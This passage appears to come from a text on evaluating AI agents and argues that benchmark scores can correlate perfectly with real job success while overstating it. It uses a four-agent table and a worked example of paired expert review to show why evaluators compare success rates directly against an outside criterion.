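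| Agent | Benchmark score | Success at the real job |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% |
| B | 70% | 30% |
| C | 80% | 40% |
| D | 90% | 50% |

The correlation is perfect, but every score is 40 points too high. More generally, write $S$ for the score and $T$ for the success rate on representative tasks. If

$$S = \alpha + \beta T$$

with $\beta$ above zero, the correlation is exactly 1 whatever the value of $\alpha$. A correlation measures only whether the agents that are above average on one measure are also above average on the other. Before his analysis, Zhu rescaled every benchmark to an average of zero, which is normal practice in factor analysis but removes all information about the level. Desai and colleagues compared rankings, which contain no information about the level either.

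Agreement between benchmarks doesn't show that they measure the target capability, because they may share a fault. Two coding benchmarks that both accept incomplete repairs can agree closely and both overstate how often the repairs work. Their agreement could make users more confident in the wrong figure, and adding a third benchmark with the same kind of grader would not reveal the error.

An evaluator needs an outside criterion to reveal the error, such as the maintainers' decisions in the METR study on whether to merge patches that had passed the tests. The criterion has to use the same units as the score. A success rate can be compared with another success rate, but not with an Elo rating from a leaderboard, because no Elo rating corresponds to a particular share of finished jobs. A high correlation between the score and the criterion isn't enough, as the four agents show, so the evaluator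 has to subtract one rate from the other.

Scoring the same work with both the benchmark and expert review reduces the effect of chance, as it does when checking a language-model grader. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 benchmark tasks, and experts then check all 100 results against the standard of the real job. They reject 25 of the passes and accept 5 of the failures, so the true success rate is 40% and the benchmark overstates it by 20 points. The 95% margin of error on that 20-point difference is about 10 points. It would have been about 14 points if the experts had judged 100 different tasks.

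With outside results for several systems, an evaluator can estimate how to convert benchmark scores to real success rates. For the four agents, the evaluator would subtract 40 points from each score. The conversion may not hold for a new agent, especially if its developers trained it for the benchmark. Evaluators therefore have to repeat the outside check on new systems, even if scores still correlate well with outside results for all the others.
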